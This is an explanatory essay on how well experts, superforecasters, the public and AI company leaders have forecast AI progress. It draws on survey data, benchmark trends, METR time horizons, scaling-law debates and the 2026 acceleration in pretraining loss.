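Katja Grace of AI Impacts leads the longest-running series of surveys. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a rerun in summer 2022, with almost the same questions and authors from the same two conferences. In 2023 the team added four more venues. For the fourth survey, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, according to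 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). After the team removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 answers remained. It published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

The best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asks other respondents about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

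| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It moved 12 years earlier in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. A later recalculation put the 2022 date at 2060, which makes the 2023 shift 13 years. The expected wait has shrunk from 45 years to 18.

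The forecasts in the last two columns contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, yet respondents expected machines to reach all occupations between 56 and 105 years after all tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest possible causes. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents have to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines will take over late. These examples may make full automation seem further away. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

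Wording had similar effects on narrower questions. Alexander points out that the 2016 experts said 2020 when asked for the year when AI would have an even chance of being able to classify unfamiliar images, but gave a probability of only 50% when asked about 2026. Most of them had probably never thought about the question, so any single date is not very reliable. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same and both dates have moved earlier since 2022.

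Low response rates distort the results only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Grace says in her *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to take part. She also cites an analysis of 199 surveys that implies a response rate of about 10% for a mailing list as long as hers. In 2023 the team compared respondents with people who hadn't replied and found that researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 16% less likely than average to answer. Those who did answer expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

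The 2024 sample probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These staff are the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

### The same waiting time, six years later

High-level machine intelligence hasn't arrived, so the surveys can be scored only on narrower milestones. By Alexander's count, experts surveyed in 2016 predicted six milestones too early and six too late, while those surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones reached by mid-2023.

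Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a waiting time that sounds right for a task of that difficulty, and would choose the same one in any year. If people always put a medium-hard task about seven years away and AI does it in 2023, the 2016 forecast is about right and the 2022 forecast is about six years too late, even though the researchers have not become worse at their jobs.

Both surveys included the same 32 milestones, so he could check this roughly. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts would have stayed the same if respondents had fixed dates in mind, and moved six years later if they had fixed waiting times in mind. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two, so the good score of 2016 was partly luck.

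Respondents were also poor at guessing which tasks AI would do first. The 2022 experts expected Angry Birds soonest. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected a task and whether AI had done it a year later.

The experts' errors in the 2022 survey were mostly on language tasks. In the Planned Obsolescence essay, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that within months of the survey, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were answering open-ended factual questions and writing history essays, tasks the experts had expected to be years away. Minerva's large gain on the MATH benchmark was published while the survey was still open, so some of the experts could have anticipated the faster progress.

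People who forecast as a hobby do somewhat better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened, but by less on AI questions (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points). AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may just ask harder questions about it.

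### Experts against superforecasters

The researchers in these surveys know a lot about AI, but few have practised forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes when the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

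Four of the 38 asked how good AI would become. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (factual knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

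The superforecasters were further off than the experts on the two language tests as well as in mathematics. The same general improvement in language models led to all four outcomes. If we count them as a single event, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. It would favour them by 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, because we could then multiply the ratios between the columns (about 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7).

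Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. The experts leaned towards fast progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their AI forecasts more accurate but their climate forecasts less accurate.

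Individually, members of both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend formula. A panel of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants.

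One forecast for 2030 already looks badly wrong. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of that year to cost between $100 million and $180 million. In 2023, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

### Bio Anchors

Cotra had expected much higher spending. In 2020, at the foundation Open Philanthropy, she wrote a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Nobody had a trend line for overall AI ability, so she extended trends in its inputs. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and then when somebody could afford it.

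For the amount of calculation she looked to biology. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person who learns for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, uses 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution together used perhaps 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most weight to figures between these extremes, which she derived from the number of examples a network the size of a brain might need. The forecast date is the first year in which

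S × H × A ≥ R

S is the money spent on the largest training run, H is the number of operations a dollar buys, A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the number of operations needed since 2020, and R is the number needed with 2020 algorithms. Cotra was very uncertain about R, so the model gives a wide range of dates, with a median around 2050.

The event hasn't happened, so nobody can score that date, but we can compare the assumptions with what followed. Cotra was right to treat training compute as a main driver of progress and to expect that companies would soon spend vastly more on it. She assumed a billion-dollar training run by 2025, at least five times what the tournament's participants later expected for 2030.

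Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 now look too slow. She assumed that spending would double every two years, that operations per dollar would double every two and a half, and that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Together these multiply what developers can achieve by about 2.5 a year. Recently, training compute has grown fivefold a year and better methods have at least halved the requirement each year, which makes the factor ten or more. If R were a million times beyond what developers could achieve, they would need 15 years to reach it at Cotra's rate and six at the recent one. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

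### Time horizons and the LEAP panel

Many forecasters now follow a different measure. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. It fits a curve of this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

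Here p(t) is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, the horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is three hours. Horizons are measured by how long tasks take a person, and the AI may need more or less time.

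The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its LEAP panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters since the summer of 2025. It also surveys members of the public. From 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked for forecasts of the longest horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

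The horizon would have had to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, the average rate METR had measured from 2019 to early 2025. Progress had sped up since then, but the typical panelist evidently expected the older rate. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

The superforecasters, previously the cautious group, gave the earliest date in this wave. They expected an 8-hour horizon by 2028, the experts by 2030, and the public by 2037.

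An earlier survey wave had gone out of date even faster. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is smaller than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader commented under the article that earlier models had already solved three between them.

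### One year ahead

Forecasts for a single year have been more accurate. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers what would happen in 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought it had more than a 10% chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction, so they weren't a representative sample. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

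| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Small software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
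| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Among the benchmarks, the forecasters missed badly only on cybersecurity, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny. Two of the other forecasts were easier than they appear in the table, because new results came out while the survey was open. OpenAI's new model, o3, raised the best score to 72% on software repairs and 24% on FrontierMath, and the organisers added these figures to the survey.

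Forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Many expected revenue to double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. They also greatly overestimated how many Americans would worry about technology.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate, so expecting fast progress in general wasn't enough to do well. Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, came third.

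### Todd's ranking of experts, the public and company leaders

Todd compared these groups in October 2026, using forecasts from the previous 18 months, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. For example, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd also scored five of his own forecasts. Three fell within his stated range, and two were much too slow.

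He found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and then just slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predict will happen in six months takes six to 18 months. They do have an advantage, since they see models before anyone else and decide how much to spend on the next ones.

Todd compared his own forecasts with other people's, and he chose which ones to count. Most of those he counted concern test scores and revenue, which rose quickly. He adds that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now.

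### Forecasts that ran fast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario that describes in detail how AI might take over its own development and surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. Its writers chose the year they thought most likely, but their medians were later because they also saw a fair chance that it would take much longer. Readers often mistook 2027 for the date the writers expected.

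*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened, and estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on software repairs had risen only to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. At the 65% pace, the leap from fully automated programming to AI far beyond human ability, which the scenario places in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

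They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of that rise may come from dropping the old predictions for mid-2025, including the one about software repairs. They also listed clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario, and the public had paid less attention to AI than predicted.

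Three months later the same group decided that its forecasts had been too slow. METR had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mainly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. However, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace plausible, and the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

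Data on everyday work at Google and OpenAI point the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By that measure, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* forecast are more than 100 times too long. The comparison isn't like for like, because the forecast was for standard test tasks, which are tidier than real work and which specialists finish much faster than METR's testers do. But it does mean that a pace of 75% on benchmarks and revenue can't simply be applied to useful work.

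Most of the boldest claims by company leaders can't be scored yet. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Elon Musk's forecast that it would arrive by the end of 2026, now less than a month away. Altman has said ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", but gave no date.

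### Who did best

On questions about AI since 2022, experts have usually been more accurate than superforecasters, but both have underestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027* and AI company leaders have overestimated it on most measures, though their errors have often been smaller than the experts'. The most accurate numerical forecasts were the one-year medians of people who follow AI closely.

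Such a ranking rests on less evidence than the number of questions suggests. If the errors on n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average tells us about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions would. With a correlation of 0.5, the 32 milestones in the researcher surveys are worth about two independent questions. The four AI outcomes in the tournament are worth 1.6. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but a single line of research, language models trained with ever more compute, decided most of these questions.

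That line of research has sped up since 2022, so forecasters who habitually expect fast progress have scored well. Forecasters with the same habit would have scored badly in the 1960s, and they did score badly on hydrogen. The accuracy of *AI 2027* also partly reflects survivorship bias, because nobody now grades the forecasts that competed with it.

Accuracy over a year or two may not extend to longer forecasts either. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no relation to their beliefs about risks by 2100. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

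## What the cases share, where they differ, and what made them hard to predict

Forecasters have predicted AI milestones both too early and too late, sometimes by decades. The table compares five capabilities that experts thought were far off with one that its promoter thought was near.

| Capability | Forecast | Years until it arrived | New ingredient | Did the measured trend jump? | Who came closer |
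|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing calls like an average transcriber | Speech researchers, 2009: 2035 | 7 (disputed) | Deep networks to score sounds | Yes, after a flat decade | Almost nobody; the builders hoped for about half the gain |
| Translating like a person | Bar-Hillel, 1960: never | About 58 to 65 | Networks trained on translations, then language models | Large gain in 2016, no long series | AI researchers, 2016: 2024 |
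| Telling cats from dogs | Vision experts, 2007: hard to pass 60% | 1 to reach 83%, about 6 to reach 99% | Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet | Yes, on ImageNet in 2012 | A few neural network researchers |
| Beating a top Go player | Coulom, 2014: about ten years | 2 | Networks to choose moves and judge positions, far more hardware | Hardly | Yamashita, 2011: four years |
| Solving a Millennium-class problem | AI researchers, 2024: about 2054 | 2 | Language models trained on checkable answers | Yes, on the MATH benchmark in 2022 | Schmidt, 2025 |
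| Driving anywhere without help | Musk, 2015: about two years | Not yet, after 11 | None so far | No | Brooks, 2018 |

In all five early cases, a neural network learned from examples what engineers had previously designed by hand or handled with simple statistics. The cases have little else in common. Go programs had been getting stronger for decades, speech recognisers had not improved for ten years, and nobody had a long record of AI scores in mathematics.

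### Thresholds

Some of the surprise is arithmetic. A threshold effect is a sudden change in usefulness or test score caused by a gradual change in an underlying quantity. If a speech recogniser gets each word wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, it gets a ten-word sentence entirely right with probability

(1 − e)¹⁰

If errors are independent, the chance of transcribing a ten-word sentence without a mistake is 6% at a word error rate of 25%, 35% at 10% and 60% at 5%. Someone who dictates messages might find the first recogniser useless but be willing to pay for the last.

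Real errors aren't independent, which makes the threshold less sharp. They cluster in noisy recordings and unfamiliar accents, and one wrong word can lead the language model to get the next one wrong. Suppose half the sentences are noisy, with 40% of words wrong, and half are clear, with 10% wrong. The average error rate is still 25%, but about 18% of the sentences are entirely right, three times as many as the formula gives.

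Test scores bend in a similar way because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians often convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the log-odds rise by 1 every year, a score of 2% becomes 5%, 13%, 29%, 53% and then 75%. The underlying progress is steady, but extending a straight line through the first two scores gives only 17% for the final year.

Go fits this explanation well. A program far weaker than the champion almost never wins, so it can improve for years without making the news. AlphaGo's playing strength was not far above the extrapolated trend, but news coverage focused on who won.

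Thresholds don't explain the surprises in object recognition or mathematics, because the log-odds of a correct answer began rising faster in both. In the ImageNet contest, they rose by 0.12 from 2010 to 2011 and by 0.57 from 2011 to 2012. They then rose by 0.4 to 0.65 a year until 2015, so the faster pace that began with AlexNet lasted. On MATH, the forecasters' central estimate implied a rise of about 0.7 in the first year, but the actual rise was 2.6.

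High standards can also make steady progress look like failure. A self-driving car, for example, must be far more reliable than 99%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model in which an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Under that model, an AI that succeeds half the time at 12-hour tasks succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time only at tasks of about ten minutes.

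When a job has several steps, a modest gain on each can look like a leap. Dwarkesh Patel's *What I learned this week* explains the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model this way. Earlier models could find single flaws in software, while Mythos could chain about five of them into a working attack. If the chance of getting each of five steps right rises from 50% to 80%, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 33%.

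### The method that experts extrapolated

Specialists tend to know the current method's limits well and to base their forecasts on them. In 2003 speech researchers expected hidden Markov models to last until about 2040. In 2011 most vision researchers were still trying to design better features. By the end of 2016, neural networks trained with more data and computation had displaced the leading methods in speech, vision, translation and Go.

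Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first but later holds progress back. He argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually work better, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

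Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who made the cautious forecasts about driving, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had built into convolutional networks the knowledge that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. The objection is strong, because without that knowledge AlexNet would have needed far too many weights to run on two gaming cards. The machine learning researcher Max Welling added that Sutton had left out data. A program can do without human knowledge only when it has plenty of examples to learn from.

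The evidence from self-driving cars supports the critics so far. Tesla relies on cameras and a network trained on its customers' driving, which is close to what Sutton would recommend. Waymo adds laser sensors and detailed maps, and its service is much larger than Tesla's. Sutton could answer that it is too early to judge.

Sutton's lesson is hard to use for forecasting because it gives no dates. A speech researcher who believed it in 1990 would have backed neural networks twenty years too early, and might have lost their funding long before 2010. The lesson also doesn't identify which general method will work. Hidden Markov models were also a general statistical method, and Sutton counts their success over hand-written rules among his examples.

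### What a task turns out to need

Pierce thought transcription needed a native speaker's intelligence, and Bar-Hillel thought translation needed an encyclopedia that nobody could write. Both started from how people do the task. *The AI Progress Paradox*, published on the blog Second Thoughts when GPT-4 was new, says this method can make a task seem either harder or easier for a machine than it is. Almost anyone would have said that an exam in college-level biology required a lot of reasoning, but GPT-4 passed it with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of facts.

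Driving required solving more problems, and each solution exposed another problem, so the known requirements grew even as the cars improved. Engineers can't learn what problems fire hoses and emergency crews cause until their cars stay in lane well enough to encounter them. One of Cruise's cars drove into wet concrete. The essay's author knew of nobody who had foreseen that people would put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis to confuse the cars.

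Household robots may be in the same position. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure that robots complete 12% of real household tasks. On a test of graduate-level science questions, by contrast, models' scores rose in about a year from 39%, well below the scores of the experts who took it, to above the experts' range. Unlike a fixed set of questions, a kitchen can present new difficulties.

This explains the direction of many forecasting errors better than the bitter lesson does, but mostly in hindsight. In 1969 nobody could have measured how much understanding is needed to transcribe speech without first building a recogniser that had no understanding.

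### Smooth inputs and uneven abilities

It was easy to see that computation was getting cheaper and that companies were spending more on it, but much harder to predict how much this would improve performance on a particular task.

Developers can predict a language model's loss. This is the average prediction error on text the model hasn't seen, and for a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words) it is

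L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It could also predict how often GPT-4 would solve some programming problems, but it said that other abilities remained hard to forecast.

Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues had collected such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected that the cause was its design, which reads text only from left to right. Google's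 PaLM beat chance with the same left-to-right design and about eight times the training compute.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps result from researchers' choice of metric. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to score at all, its score follows the same curve as in the ten-word sentence example. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also made jumps appear in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

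A defender of emergence can reply that the harsh metric is the one that matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. Both sides can be right, since a forecaster could track the smooth metric and use it to calculate when the harsh one will rise, though this may not work in practice.

Scaling laws for average loss often don't predict scores on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) attributes this to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The probability of the right answer has risen, as the scaling law would suggest, but the larger model picks the wrong answer. Forecasting the score requires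 predicting how the probability of every wrong option changes on every question, and average loss contains almost no information about that.

Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2024 that models of different sizes do about equally well at the same loss. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother metrics. So Schaeffer's criticism doesn't apply to at least some thresholds.

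In OpenAI's models, small drops in loss came with large gains in ability. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code and could hold a conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability the models gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels of loss.

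Even the inputs are uncertain. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the reduction at about sixfold a year. Across the three model families they could use, the plausible range was from no reduction to fiftyfold.

### How rare large jumps are

A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far larger than its past trend would produce. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 37 technological trends and by 2020 had found ten events that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons and the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable. The researchers picked many of the trends because someone suspected a jump, so such events are rarer in technology as a whole than in this sample.

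The AI cases look modest on this scale. ImageNet error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and another drop of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, seven points lower, which put it about three years ahead of that trend. Two earlier contests are a poor basis for a trend, but the jump was far less than a century of progress.

Speech recognition shows a weakness in measuring discontinuities by years ahead of trend, because the result depends on which past period sets the trend. Progress was flat in the 2000s, so extending that trend puts any gain infinitely many years ahead, while extending the rapid progress of the 1990s makes the 2011 network late.

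Because jumps are rare, a forecaster should be slow to predict that a smooth curve will jump next year. Their rarity is a weaker reason to expect the slope to stay the same, and most of the surprises in AI look more like changes of slope.

### Joining benchmarks into one line

A trend on one benchmark is little help in predicting which ability will improve next. Second Thoughts notes in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that someone in 2013 could have estimated the speech recognition scores of 2015, but had no way to anticipate that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

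Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tried to solve this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model with capability C gets a score of

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where α describes how quickly scores rise. On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. If a benchmark has D = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through others that took both. Epoch AI's regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach.

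The best models gained 0.55 units a year. To test this kind of forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the data available at the start of September 2024 and extended it. They chose that date as the worst moment for the method, just before the appearance of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. All the models that set records over the following year were reasoning models, yet the line's predictions for that year were only slightly too low. Such a small error in a difficult test is encouraging, but the test covered only one year and used a scale they designed afterwards.

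The scale is less helpful for predicting what a future model will do. If the line is extended to October 2028, it reaches 4.4 units, which Ho and colleagues translate into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a range from 2.6 to 30. They also warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks. While every model scores near zero, it is hard to tell from the data whether a test is slightly or far out of reach, which is what forecasters most want to know.

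In simulations, such an index usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations where the speed didn't change. With that false alarm rate, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6, so a forecaster who thought an acceleration was 20% likely should raise that to about 40% after an alarm.

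On real data, the method finds that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the time reasoning models arrived, but one of its measures shows none. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

People disagree about whether a second acceleration followed. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, but has not doubled twice for any company. Many people credit AI coding assistants for Anthropic's gain, but it could instead have come from reasoning training, which would have given OpenAI the same benefit a year earlier. We can't tell which explanation is right from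 a trend line fitted to the best models across all companies.

### The loss curve of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. That factor ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

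The factor is so large partly because the earlier rate was so low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of research gains at once. The numbers are compatible with that. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or 0.06 a year. Steady research progress at that rate would produce much the same chart if the gains were delayed and then arrived together.

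OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI doing the research. Ord has suggested that the acceleration might be a measurement artefact.

Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own bent when loss did, as they should have if loss drove everything. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives one reason. Loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes next. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876,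 but scores only 137.

METR's researchers proposed another explanation on 5 December: models also differ in how well they use additional output, so test scores can rise while loss stays the same.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to about 0.68–0.70. Starting from 0.76, models would reach 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate and in almost three years at the older rate. He writes that he doesn't know what those abilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

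### Holes in the record

All of these lines need data, and Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how much is available. To estimate how ability changes with training compute, a forecaster needs measurements of both for the same systems. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Companies had not disclosed training compute for most of the closed models, including all those from 2026, and METR had not measured any of the 35 open models.

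Changing the test can also distort the trend. When Costa compared seven systems on METR's old and new task sets, each doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. An analyst who joined the two series would see a speed-up caused by the change of tasks. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require testing about 31 systems on both sets.

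The evidence also comes from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 measurements in the sample, so a flaw in its methods would affect nearly three quarters of them. Costa chose the sample himself and doesn't claim that it includes every measurement.

None of this rules out a simpler forecast that ignores computation and extrapolates the trend in time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human working times included. This changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every four months, such an error shifts the predicted date for reaching a given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers got the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

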